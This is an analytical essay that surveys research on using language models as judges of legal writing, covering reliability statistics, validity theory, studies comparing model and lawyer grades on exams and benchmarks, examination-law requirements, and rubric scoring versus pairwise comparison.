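Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether KR-20 measures anything about the judge. He constructed 210 short answers to science questions, so that he knew which of ten checklist items each answer met, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was .522 for the judge's marks and .523 for the correct ones, so even a flawless grader would have scored rather poorly. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how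 much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from .01 to .68.

Because the same judge marks everything with the same prompt, KR-20 can't separate the judge's habits from the properties of the answers and the checklist. For a legal rubric, a low KR-20 may be a good sign, since experts try to write items that test different things. To learn about the judge, an evaluator needs correct verdicts for some of the texts, or at least several versions of the prompt to see whether the wording changes the marks. Measured against Zhu's correct verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite.

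### One judge against a panel

Studies often report that a judge model agrees with experts better than the experts agree with each other. This comparison may be unfair. If the study compares the judge with the experts' average but compares each expert with another individual expert, the judge has the easier target, because averaging removes much of the noise from the grades.

Suppose that the grades of any two of Klein and Hart's 17 law professors correlate at .58, the reliability of a single professor's grade. Each professor's grades would then correlate at about .74 with the average of the other 16. A judge model that correlated at .70 with the panel's average would seem to do better than the professors, who correlate at only .58 with each other, but it would agree with the average less than a typical professor does.

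Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, made a fairer comparison. They tested 11 models, all now old, on 20 datasets. Where several people had judged the same items, they measured how closely each person agreed with the group's combined judgement and compared the models against that. With a few exceptions, the models agreed with the group much less than individual people did. On graded tasks, the models also matched non-experts better than experts, so they may also match lawyers less well on legal work.

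*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal version of this comparison. The test requires at least three human graders, and the paper recommends 50 to 100 texts. Suppose three lawyers have graded a set of memos. The evaluator sets one lawyer aside and checks, memo by memo, whether that lawyer or the judge came closer to the other two. If the other two gave a memo 9 and 11 points, the lawyer set aside gave it 7 and the judge gave it 10, the judge wins that memo. The evaluator repeats this for each lawyer and tests whether the judge's share of wins is high enough. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the lawyers.

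"High enough" includes an allowance for cost. Because experts are expensive, a judge can pass if the data show that it is less than 20 percentage points behind an expert. With 400 memos, a judge could pass even if each lawyer had been closer on half of them and the judge on only 40%. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price. Evaluators who disagree with the allowance can change it.

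Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt without examples.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version of the test that doesn't require the same people to grade every text. It replaces one human grade per text with the judge's and checks whether disagreement in the panel rises by more than a tenth. With 18 mostly newer models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of 201 pairings, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. The test seems to work when the right answers are known. On a set of labelled images, it accepted eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

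No judge passed on a dataset about persuasiveness, a quality that matters in both advocacy and negotiation. The human graders had a Krippendorff's alpha of .31, so a panel of humans and a judge needed an alpha above about .24 to pass, but even the best judge lowered it to .18. Passing means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below .1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below .2. Agreement among readers of fiction may often be that low.

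Both versions reward conformity. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict or, for numerical grades, the mean. If half of the examiners gave a script 2 points and half gave it 11, the ideal judge would give it 6.5, a grade none of them chose. A judge would do worse on the test for noticing an error every examiner had missed.

### Validity as an argument

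To check whether the panel is right, an evaluator needs to explain what it means to measure quality. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't observe personality traits directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces construct validity to Cronbach and Meehl's work in 1955 and proposes applying it to language models.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, treated validity as a property of the conclusions that people draw from a score. On this view, no judge model is valid in general. Its scores may support the conclusion that system A cites more relevant cases than system B and still be useless for deciding whether a law firm can send A's memos to clients. Kane's approach is to write out the argument from score to decision and look for evidence for every step. For the law firm, the steps would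 be roughly these:

1. The score reflects how good the graded memos are.
2. The system would get a similar score on other memos of the same kind, and from other competent graders.
3. Doing well on these test memos goes with doing well on real files.
4. A system with this score is good enough for the firm to use.

Agreement with lawyers supports the first step and part of the second. It provides no evidence about real files or about how many bad memos the firm can accept. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity.

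*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) criticises this account for defining validity so broadly that it is hard to say where anyone has established it. The paper contrasts it with the view of the psychometrician Denny Borsboom that a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. His definition is narrower, and an experiment can partly test whether a score meets it.

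Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, applied validity theory to judge models. They used a scheme with seven kinds of evidence, which would look like this for a judge that grades legal memos:

| Kind of validity | Question for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to a lawyer? |
| Content | Does the rubric cover everything that matters in a memo? |
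| Convergent | Do the scores go with other measures, such as lawyers' grades? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores also follow something else, such as polished prose? |
| Predictive | Do high-scoring memos need fewer corrections later? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what people already know, for example that partners write better memos than students? |
| Consequential | What happens when a firm relies on the scores? |

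Early studies of judge models relied mainly on correlations with human grades, a form of evidence called convergent validity. Chehbouni and colleagues show how weak even that evidence was for SummEval, a popular collection of graded news summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while viewing five summaries together. Later studies asked judge models to rate single summaries from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or to compare two. One study gave the judge its own definition of fluency, and another gave none. A correlation between two sets of grades called "fluency" doesn't show that the graders were assessing the same thing.

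A judge can also be asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the false statements made by each of several cooperating AI agents. Its judge looked for any statement incompatible with the truth, so it also penalised agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judge models made the same error. A judge model grading legal briefs with the same instruction would mark down a brief for quoting the other side's bad argument to rebut it.

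A follow-up paper, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), turns these ideas into 45 questions for evaluators to answer when they publish results. The questions include what the criteria miss, whose values they embed and what harm a wrong score could do. The answers make the argument easier to inspect, but someone still has to test it.

### Changing a text on purpose

Researchers can test a judge without an overall human grade by editing a text in a way that has a known effect on its quality. The score should change if the edit makes the text better or worse, and stay the same otherwise.

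*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test for judges that compare pairs of answers. On 102 tasks, judges were given two identical answers, which should tie, and separately a good answer and one that the benchmark had rejected. Two versions of Qwen never preferred one of the identical answers. With a neutral prompt, they chose the better of two different answers 82% and 87% of the time, but with a stricter prompt only 59% and 79%. A good average can also hide a weakness on one type of task. In a larger test, another judge met the researchers' overall threshold but chose the benchmark's preferred answer in only 58 of 154 tasks on following precise instructions when given the strict prompt.

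Chen and colleagues tested both conditions with much finer changes, on judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. In a claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin, for example, replacing "this basin" with "all basins" widens the scope, and replacing "may improve" with "substantially improves" strengthens the claim. Both edits should change the verdict, while reformatting the sentence or reordering its clauses should not. To avoid testing one model against another's opinion, the researchers had three people decide what each edit did to the claim, and excluded the kinds of edit on which they disagreed too often.

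On average, the seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the important ones. Widening a claim's scope to a new domain changed 44.5% of verdicts, while strengthening a claim by removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21%. In a legal memo, the difference between "the clause may be enforceable" and "the clause is enforceable" can decide what the client does.

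The 31.9% figure partly reflects the experiment's design. Chen and colleagues used a cut-off to turn graded scores into verdicts, so a score could move in the right direction without changing the verdict. The experiment also used single scientific claims, and a similar test with legal memos could give different results. The experiment still shows why consistency is not enough. The two LP-Eval judges that gave every proposition the top mark would pass any test of whether scores stay the same after harmless edits, but would fail every test of whether scores change after important ones.

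These experiments suit qualities that an editor can change in isolation. A lawyer can delete an exception from a memo or swap the parties in an indemnity clause and be sure the document is worse. Making a story slightly less moving without changing anything else is much harder, and readers might disagree about whether the editor succeeded.

### The standard for human graders

Defenders of judge models can reply that human grading has never met this standard either. Law schools don't test professors by secretly removing an exception from an essay to see whether the grade falls. The professors in Klein and Hart's study gave higher grades to longer answers, and the examiners in Hufeld's study disagreed widely about the same scripts. A review of twenty years of human evaluation of computer-generated text, cited by Chehbouni and colleagues (2025), found vague instructions, missing definitions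 and no shared practice.

The reply is partly right. Even the experiment with edited claims doesn't show that people would do better, because the annotators saw both versions of each claim together and had to say what had changed. Nobody measured how often they would have changed their verdicts when grading the versions separately. A judge model also only needs to be better than the available alternative, which for most benchmarks is one hurried expert or none.

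However, the main evidence for judge models is their agreement with human grades, and this is poor evidence that they measure quality if human grades are themselves a poor measure of it. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they share a bias. Replacing a panel of people with one judge model also exposes every grade to the same quirks. Human graders should therefore take the tests with altered texts too, under the same conditions as the judge, to show directly whether replacing them loses anything.

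## Do judge models grade legal work as lawyers do?

Judge models' agreement with lawyers' grades ranges from close to almost none, depending largely on what the evaluator tells the models about the case. Studies use different tasks, judges and statistics, so an agreement score of .60 in one may be as good as .80 in another. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which the same model graded the same scripts with and without guidance.

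### No guidance on the case

The worst results come from German criminal law. Nagl reports an experiment in which open models graded students' take-home case solutions. The models had a few examples but no sample solution or rubric, and their grades had a near-zero or negative correlation with research assistants' grades. In another study in his survey, a judge model given only a general instruction to rate correctness produced ratings that correlated with legal experts' ratings at .02 to .08.

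A judge model without guidance has to solve the case itself before it can tell whether the student has, so its own legal ability matters a great deal. *GradeLegal* (2026) tested GPT-5 on German scripts from earlier studies. When GPT-5 had no solution or grading scheme, its weighted kappa with the human graders was .31 on criminal law and .58 on public law. On four final exams at American law schools, GPT-5's grades from a bare prompt correlated with the professor's at .66 to .80. The near-zero result therefore reflects the open models used in that experiment as much as the lack of guidance.

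### A reference answer

LEXam is a collection of questions from 340 Swiss law exams, and its judge model is given the professor's reference answer. Nagl reports that this judge passed the alternative annotator test against three experts, so by that test's standard it could replace one of them. But the experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only .49, which made the standard fairly easy to meet.

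In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini graded 45 German case solutions using a reference solution and ten general criteria, and three reviewers graded each solution blind. The judge's grades correlated at .76 with the reviewers' average. Reliability was .63 for a single reviewer and .84 for the average of three, which implies that another reviewer's grades would have correlated with that average at about √(.63 × .84) = .73. The judge therefore agreed with the reviewers' average about as well as another reviewer would have.

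On a typical solution, the judge's grade differed from the reviewers' average by 2.7 points on the German scale of 0 to 18, though the judge was no harsher or more lenient overall. That difference is close to the three-point gap that triggers a third examiner in the Bavarian state exam. The judge and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution.

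*BenGER* also ran the alternative annotator test separately on solutions by people and by language models. On the human-written solutions, some of which were written with AI help, GPT-5.4-mini passed by doing well enough against three of the five reviewers. On the 15 model-written solutions, it failed against all five, and its correlation with the reviewers' average was only .64. The other five judge models tested also did worse on the model-written solutions.

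This is a problem for benchmarks of legal AI, because every answer they grade comes from a model. However, the evidence is thin, because the test compared the judge with each reviewer on only 7 to 21 solutions, while its designers recommend 50 to 100. A judge can fail because there are too few solutions to show that it is good enough. The pass is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers the judge could replace runs from 15% to 95%.

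### A rubric for the task

Two experiments compared the same judge with and without a rubric or grading scheme. In one, reported in *GradeLegal*, giving GPT-5 the grading scheme and the sample solution raised its weighted kappa from .31 to .60 on criminal law and from .58 to .91 on public law. The scheme helped more than the solution did. But Nagl notes that the same additions lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a newer version of the model, and that the public-law figures come from only 16 scripts.

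In the second experiment, *Grading Machines* (2026), Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from the American finals. Nagl reports that the model's correlation with the professor's grades rose to between .78 and .93 when it had the professor's rubric. A more detailed rubric seemed to help, but asking the model for a separate score on each element of the rubric added nothing.

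Three benchmarks have tested judge models on AI systems' answers, using rubrics written for each question. Shi and colleagues had at least three legal experts grade a sample of answers for PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal practice. For LexRubric, which also covers Chinese law, Chen and colleagues had three experts apply the yes-or-no items for 50 questions to answers from six systems. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), American attorneys wrote yes-or-no items for 413 research questions, and three attorneys checked 341 of the judge models' verdicts. The table gives the results for these benchmarks and the American finals.

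| Material | Judge model | Judge and lawyers | Lawyers among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| American finals | GPT-5 | *r* = .78 to .93 with one professor | Only one question regraded |
| PLawBench | Gemini 3 Pro | *r* = .72 to .86 with the experts' average, by task | *r* = .84 to .88, each expert with the average |
| LexRubric | Qwen3.6-27B | κ = .59 with single experts | Not reported |
| Legal Research Bench | Judges from three providers | κ = .71 to .73 with the majority | κ = .64 between two attorneys |

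The comparison on Legal Research Bench, in which the judges appear to beat the attorneys, favours the judges because it measures their agreement with a majority vote but measures the attorneys' agreement with each other. Suppose half of the items are met and attorneys make mistakes independently. A kappa of .64 between two attorneys then means each is right about 90% of the time. The majority of three is right about 97% of the time, and a fourth attorney would agree with it at a kappa of about .76. By that estimate, the judges were slightly worse than an attorney.

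PLawBench's comparison is instead unfair to the judge, because the average includes each expert's own grade, which inflates the experts' correlations with it. If three experts each correlate at .86 with an average that includes their own grades, they correlate at about .61 with each other, and a fourth expert would correlate with that average at about .71. So although Gemini 3 Pro looks worse than the experts in the table, it did at least as well as another expert would have.

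Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro from three candidates because it did best on this same sample, so it may do a little worse on new answers. The other two candidates' agreement with the experts varied widely by task. GPT-5.1 correlated with the experts at .81 on case analysis but only .47 on consultations, where a system had to ask a client about missing facts. Qwen3-Max did better on consultations (.85) than on case analysis (.61). Testing either judge on only one of these tasks would have given a misleading estimate of its agreement with experts on the other task.

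The American finals have almost no human baseline. A person regraded only one professor's question, and the two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5's correlation with one professor, as high as .93, is also higher than one would expect between two professors, given the .58 reliability of Klein and Hart's professors. GPT-5 had that professor's rubric, so it was probably reproducing that professor's standards rather than those of law professors in general.

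In the LexRubric study, Qwen3.6-27B gave the same verdict as an expert on 79% of the items. A ranking of the six systems based on its verdicts ordered 90% of the pairs as the experts did. Three other judge models ordered about 99% of pairs as Qwen did, but those pairs were drawn from all 18 systems in the benchmark, whose scores ran from 6% to 75%. Many of those pairs have very different scores and are easy to order, so the 99% doesn't show that judge models agree with each other more than with experts.

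Other benchmarks check only whether judge models agree with each other. The four judge models that graded the Brazilian exams in Magis-Bench ranked the systems almost identically, but no human examiner graded the answers. Pires and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and had it write answers, which scored 9.96 out of 10 on average. This shows that the judges give high marks to answers that follow the rubric closely, but not whether they would mark down an answer that covers the expected points and gets the law wrong.

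### Serious errors that judges missed

A Polish experiment shows how badly a judge model can fail at grading legal work as lawyers do. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts, and candidates for membership have two hours to write a legal decision on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave this test to three AI systems, built on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik. The systems could search legislation, commentary and earlier rulings, and nobody corrected their work. The official examining committee graded the three decisions.

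The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the three decisions on eight criteria from the committee's documents. Nagl reports that GPT-4o also had the correct legal analysis. It gave the decisions 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for "cardinal errors", meaning errors serious enough on their own to fail a script.

One possible explanation is that the criteria rewarded good writing, with 40 of the 100 points for structure, wording and style. Using the right legal provisions and analysing the facts were worth 30 points each. But even a decision with all 40 writing points needed at least 45 of the other 60 to reach 85, so the judge must also have overrated how well the decisions handled the law and the facts.

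None of the eight criteria capped the total score of a decision with a cardinal error. German guidance on grading recommends defining such errors in advance and setting a point deduction or a maximum grade for them, but nobody has tested whether this would have helped the Polish judge. Such a rule works only if the judge notices the error.

The experiment had only three decisions, and GPT-4o was already an old model. The committee graded the decisions after the exam for human candidates had ended, so it may have known that machines wrote them and graded more strictly. Still, strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 48 points between the judge's grade and the committee's. Repeating the experiment with a current judge would show whether the problem persists.

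A larger Korean study, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), found a milder form of the same leniency. It used a model to turn court judgments into trees of legal issues. In a dispute over accident insurance, for example, the main issue is whether the insurer must pay. That depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether its cause was external. A grader checks whether an answer raises each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it.

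Two groups of Korean lawyers used these rubrics to grade answers to 44 problems, and their scores agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of .87. GPT and Gemini models from 2025 or earlier used the same rubrics, but their agreement with the lawyers was only .62 to .74. Vague criteria are unlikely to explain the difference, since the lawyers agreed so closely with each other.

One judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rarely rejected an issue that the lawyers accepted, but it often accepted issues that they rejected, because it treated similar legal concepts as the same. In English law, for example, a judge would make this mistake if it accepted "termination" of a contract, which ends it for the future, where the rubric requires "rescission", which undoes it from the start.

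Larger models were more lenient than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4.1 was more lenient than GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a more capable judge will be stricter about legal concepts. A small model isn't always the better choice, though. The smallest version of Google's open model Gemma 3 that Lee and colleagues tested had an alpha of only .20 with the lawyers, against .53 for a version three times its size.

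### Three examiners and a silent rule

In the Polish and Korean studies, the lawyers largely agreed on what was wrong. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) studied what judge models do when qualified examiners disagree, in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 judge models graded the same 15 essays from a mock bar exam. All of them had the question, the official grading rule and the reference answer.

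Under the official rule, the score depends on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. The rule doesn't define "unusable" or "good", so examiners rely on their training and experience.

This worked well for ten of the essays, and the examiners and a panel of three leading judge models both had an alpha of .75. Problems arose with five essays on a question about a company director's authority, where the correct answer depended on an exception that protects outsiders who act in good faith. Three of these essays reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, not the section containing the exception.

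The grading rule doesn't cover essays that reach the right result from the wrong provision. Examiner A treated the failure to cite the right section as fatal to the reasoning and gave these essays 1 or 2 points. Examiners B and C treated it as a gap in otherwise good reasoning and gave 6 to 8. Both readings are coherent, since a lawyer who makes this mistake has either been lucky with the result or careless about citing the source.

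On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 judge models had average scores in or near B and C's range, and three fell between the two readings. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with an average of 2.3, but its scores didn't stay in A's range. No model reproduced A's reading, and models that had done better when they took the exam themselves were no closer to it.

Across all 15 essays, the three judge models agreed with one another more than the examiners did (alpha of .77 versus .36). This doesn't show that the models were more dependable graders, because the two groups were equally consistent where the rule was clear. The models' alpha was higher because they all favoured the same side of a legitimate dispute.

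Evaluators often choose the judge model that agrees best with a panel of experts, which would make the problem permanent. Suppose that B and C give an essay 7 points and A gives it 1.5, for an average of 5.2. A judge that shares the majority's reading and gives 7 is 1.8 points from the average, while one that shares A's reading and gives 1.5 is 3.7 points away. The evaluator will pick the first judge, regardless of which reading is legally better. Every system in the benchmark can then leave out the decisive section and lose few points, and the published score won't show that an expert objected.

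This kind of selection can't explain why the 26 models leaned towards B and C, since nobody had chosen them for agreeing with those examiners. The majority's reading was also more generous, so the models may simply have been lenient, as the judges in the Polish and Korean studies were. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need essays that the majority grades strictly and the minority generously.

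The disagreement also concerns only three essays, and the "majority" is two people, so a different third examiner could have made A's reading the majority view. An evaluator could ask the people responsible for the grading rule which reading is correct, or publish scores under both, rather than assume the majority is right.

### What examination law requires

Under exam law, a grade is a decision that somebody has to justify, and correlation with other graders can't show whether it meets the legal requirements. In Germany, for example, examiners must not mark a defensible answer as wrong or count the same error twice. Suppose five of 100 scripts take a defensible approach that is missing from the model solution. A judge model that wrongly fails all five and agrees with the examiner on the rest still has 95% agreement.

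Nagl found no study that tested an automatic legal grader with defensible alternatives or with errors that follow from an earlier one. He proposes doing so by altering real scripts. An examiner could change a student's decision on an early question to another defensible one and adapt the later steps to match. The script should then keep its credit. If the new decision is wrong instead, the judge should penalise that decision but not the later steps that follow correctly from it. The disagreement in *BenGER* about results reached by other routes is a reason to run such tests.

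German examiners must also give candidates the essential reasons for a grade, though not a reason for every point. Agreement statistics compare only the final marks, so a judge model that gives the right grade for a bad reason scores as well as one that gives it for a good reason. Some systems require the judge to quote the passage that earns each point. A program can check that the quotation is in the script, but not that the judge has understood it or that it deserves the points. For example, the judge might quote a rule that the student stated only to reject.

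Each examiner may set their own standards for a task but must apply them equally to every script. A judge model's standards could change during the grading if its provider updated it. Nagl cites a study in which model updates changed a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

Finally, a person must be responsible for the grade. German examiners must read every script themselves and reconsider their grade if a candidate raises a substantiated objection. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on the score, so an examiner who simply signs off a model's grade may not satisfy the law. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and most of the resulting duties apply from December 2027.

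An examiner is a useful safeguard only if they notice the judge model's mistakes. Second examiners tend to move towards a grade they have already seen, so Nagl advises examiners to form their own view before looking at the model's proposal. No one has tested whether examiners who do this would correct a confident but wrong grade, such as the 85 to 90 points in the Polish exam.

### Which uses the evidence supports

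In his October 2026 survey, Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using judge models with expert rubrics to give feedback on practice work and to benchmark legal AI. For exams that count, he concludes that it supports using them only to assist an examiner. Nagl led the work on *BenGER* and is building a rubric-based judge for German exams, and he says this may have influenced his reading of the evidence.

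He considers the case for feedback the strongest. Individual feedback has improved law students' grades, and examiners rarely have time to give much of it. A wrong comment on a practice essay also does less harm than a wrong exam grade. But no study has shown that feedback from a model improves legal learning, and a judge model that grades as generously as the Polish one could leave a student overconfident.

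A judge model could also act as a second reader and flag exam scripts on which it disagrees with the examiner. When Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest discrepancies in the American finals, they found errors by both the professor and GPT-5. This suggests that comparing the two grades can reveal mistakes by either grader, but few studies have tested it. Nagl found no study that validates grading without an examiner in exams for credit, and German law would forbid it even if a judge model were more accurate than people.

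He thinks the best-supported way to compare systems on benchmarks is to use an expert rubric and a judge that has been checked against legal experts. The Polish exam is a reason not to use such a judge to also decide whether a piece of work is fit to send out.

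## Should quality be scored against a checklist or by comparing two drafts?

Judge models often agree more closely with lawyers' grades when they are given expert rubrics. But those grades were also scores, and the lawyers had often used the same rubric, so the agreement can't show that adding up points measures quality well. The main alternative is to ask an expert which of two drafts is better.

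### The case for each method

Supporters of rubrics value them because other people can check the result. Nagl calls grading auditable when someone can separately examine the standard, its application to a text and the final decision. If an email about interim covenants loses four points for omitting the ban on new borrowing, its author can point to the sentence that mentions the ban, or argue that the ban isn't worth four points. A developer can also use the lost points to see what to fix.

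The case for comparison goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people can tell which of two things is greater more reliably than they can put a number on either. In his model, a reader's impression of a draft varies around an underlying value, so how often readers prefer one draft to another shows how far apart the two values are. Readers don't have to score drafts, so nobody has to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same idea. Alastair Pollitt, a researcher on educational assessment, developed the approach into adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses earlier verdicts to choose the next pair.

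Supporters of comparison also argue that experts recognise qualities they can't list in advance, such as persuasive force or strategic judgement. The rubric for the supplier's indemnity clause had no item for making the customer buy insurance, but a lawyer comparing two revisions could prefer the one that included this requirement.

Checklists and comparisons can both fail without anyone noticing. Graders who like a draft overall tend to mark its rubric items generously (the halo effect), so an itemised score may just reflect their general impression. Graders who compare drafts may all choose the more polished one, and their agreement would then look like evidence of quality.

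### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

The two methods are hard to test against each other because each defines quality in its own way. *JUDGMENTBENCH* avoids this problem by producing drafts of deliberately different quality and checking which method ranks them in the intended order.

The researchers took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, 16 from transactional work and 14 from litigation. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. The rubrics have between two and 26 criteria, which cover style and structure as well as substance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts, and its instructions for each task varied only in the level set for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and generated 50 drafts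 per task at each level so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good draft.

Fifty-one attorneys with a median of ten years' experience graded the drafts. For each task they graded, attorneys received one draft from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, with about 17 attorneys per task for each method. The researchers averaged the rubric scores and turned the comparisons into a ranking.

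They then measured the rank correlation between each resulting order and the intended one. With three levels, the correlation is 1 if the order is right, .5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average zero. The table also shows the number of tasks on which each method put neighbouring levels in the right order.

| Grader and method | Mean correlation with intended order | "Good" above "intermediate" | "Excellent" above "good" |
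|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys, comparison | .908 | 28 of 30 tasks | 25 of 30 tasks |
| Attorneys, rubric | .150 | 18 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4, comparison | .421 | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | −.250 | 15 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The attorneys' comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while their rubric scores did little better than chance. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.74 for rubric scoring. The rubrics did somewhat better on litigation (.429) than on transactional work (−.094), but comparison was more accurate on both.

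How much time comparison saves depends on the number of drafts. Three drafts need three scores or three comparisons, but six drafts need six scores or 15 comparisons. At the median times, comparing every pair takes longer than scoring every draft once there are six or more drafts. In the time it takes to score 18 systems on a task, an evaluator could compare about 44 of the 153 possible pairs, so each system would be compared with about five others.

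### What the intended order can prove

The gap between .908 and .150 is too large to be chance. It shows that comparison measures legal quality better only if the "excellent" drafts really were better, and in ways a good rubric should detect.

In an appendix on limitations, the researchers concede that their prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real memos can be deep but imprecise, or thorough but unclear. Separate criteria are most useful for such trade-offs, so rubrics might do better on real work. The researchers also concede that the prompts may have created stylistic differences that a reader could notice without engaging with the law. Length could be one of them, since the paper doesn't report how long the drafts at each level were.

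The attorneys' speed makes this a serious possibility. Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, which the instructions let attorneys skim or search. An attorney who compares two drafts in under two minutes, even after seeing both in an earlier pair, can't have checked many of their statements against a long merger agreement, so an "excellent" draft with a wrong section number would probably still have won.

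The rubrics may also have measured something that the prompts didn't change. All the drafts for a task came from the same model, using the same ten passages of the documents. If the "good" and "excellent" emails listed the same covenants, a rubric that gave points for listing them would correctly have scored them the same. The researchers checked whether the attorneys gave nearly everything high marks and found that the scores varied widely. But Nagl objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers, and GPT-5.4's results strengthen his objection. If the rubrics had captured the intended differences and the attorneys had merely applied them carelessly, a second grader should have ranked the drafts in the intended order, yet GPT-5.4's rubric scores put "excellent" above "good" on only seven tasks.

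Carelessness may also explain some of the result. Rubric scores had almost no correlation with the intended order in the quicker half of the evaluations (.001), but a correlation of .233 in the slower half. Comparisons did about equally well in both halves.

The results by experience raise doubts about the intended order itself. Comparison recovered that order at .737 among attorneys with four to seven years' experience, .549 among those with 12 to 15 years and .224 among those with 20 or more, though it still beat rubrics in every group. Smaller groups give noisier rankings, but the last two groups had seven attorneys each and completed similar numbers of evaluations. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion. If the most senior lawyers do disagree with the intended order, however, a method that recovers it perfectly may be measuring what a junior associate, or a language model, thinks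 good work looks like.

No two attorneys compared the same pair of drafts, so the study also can't show whether they would have chosen the same one. The rubric scores did include 206 overlapping assessments, which had a moderate reliability of .442. The .908 therefore describes the pooled verdict of about 17 attorneys per task, and the figure should be lower for a benchmark that pays one attorney per comparison.

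### A judge model in the attorneys' place

GPT-5.4 evaluated the same sets of drafts by both methods. Its rankings correlated with the attorneys' at .375 when both compared drafts and at .200 when both used rubrics. Comparison therefore helped the judge model too, but .375 is lower than the correlation between two rankings that are identical except for two adjacent drafts being swapped. Replacing the attorneys with GPT-5.4 would have changed the ranking on many tasks.

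The smaller GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the attorneys than the larger model did, at .611 with comparisons and .242 with rubrics. Both models are now several releases old, and a current one might do better. None of these figures compares a judge model with a single attorney, the alternative most evaluators could afford.

GPT-5.4 had also helped confirm that the three levels differed. In that check, it preferred the "excellent" draft to the "good" one 69 times out of 100. A judge with a 69% rate on every task would get the pooled order of these two levels right about 95% of the time with 17 sets of drafts, but in the main test GPT-5.4 got it right on only 17 of 30 tasks. The check used a different prompt, with instructions to prioritise legal accuracy and not to reward wordiness. That may explain the difference, or the judge may have been consistently right on some tasks and wrong on others.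 In either case, the judge's accuracy in a small check was a poor guide to how it would rank the levels.

### Reasons and a pass mark

By contrast, Nagl reports that on the American law finals, comparing scripts in pairs using the professor's rubric tracked the professor's grades no better than scoring each script against the rubric.

He objects to comparison mainly because a preference alone comes with no reasons and no fixed pass mark. A candidate who learns only that her script beat 60% of the others can't tell what she got wrong or whether she would have passed in a stronger year.

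Evaluators can make comparisons more informative by asking graders to explain each choice, or to flag any draft that is unacceptable even if it wins. They can also include drafts of known quality and require a new draft to beat one that only just passed. *JUDGMENTBENCH* suggests giving graders the rubric as an aid to comparison instead of a scoresheet. Nagl notes that comparisons using fixed reference drafts and a reason for each criterion have not been tested on legal answers.

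Having several lawyers compare memos is the more promising way to decide which of two systems writes better ones overall, though the evidence is weaker than the gap between .908 and .150 makes it look. The evaluator still needs explicit criteria when someone has to justify a grade, correct a draft or decide whether a draft is safe to use, even if the final ranking comes from comparisons.

### Law professors who preferred AI answers

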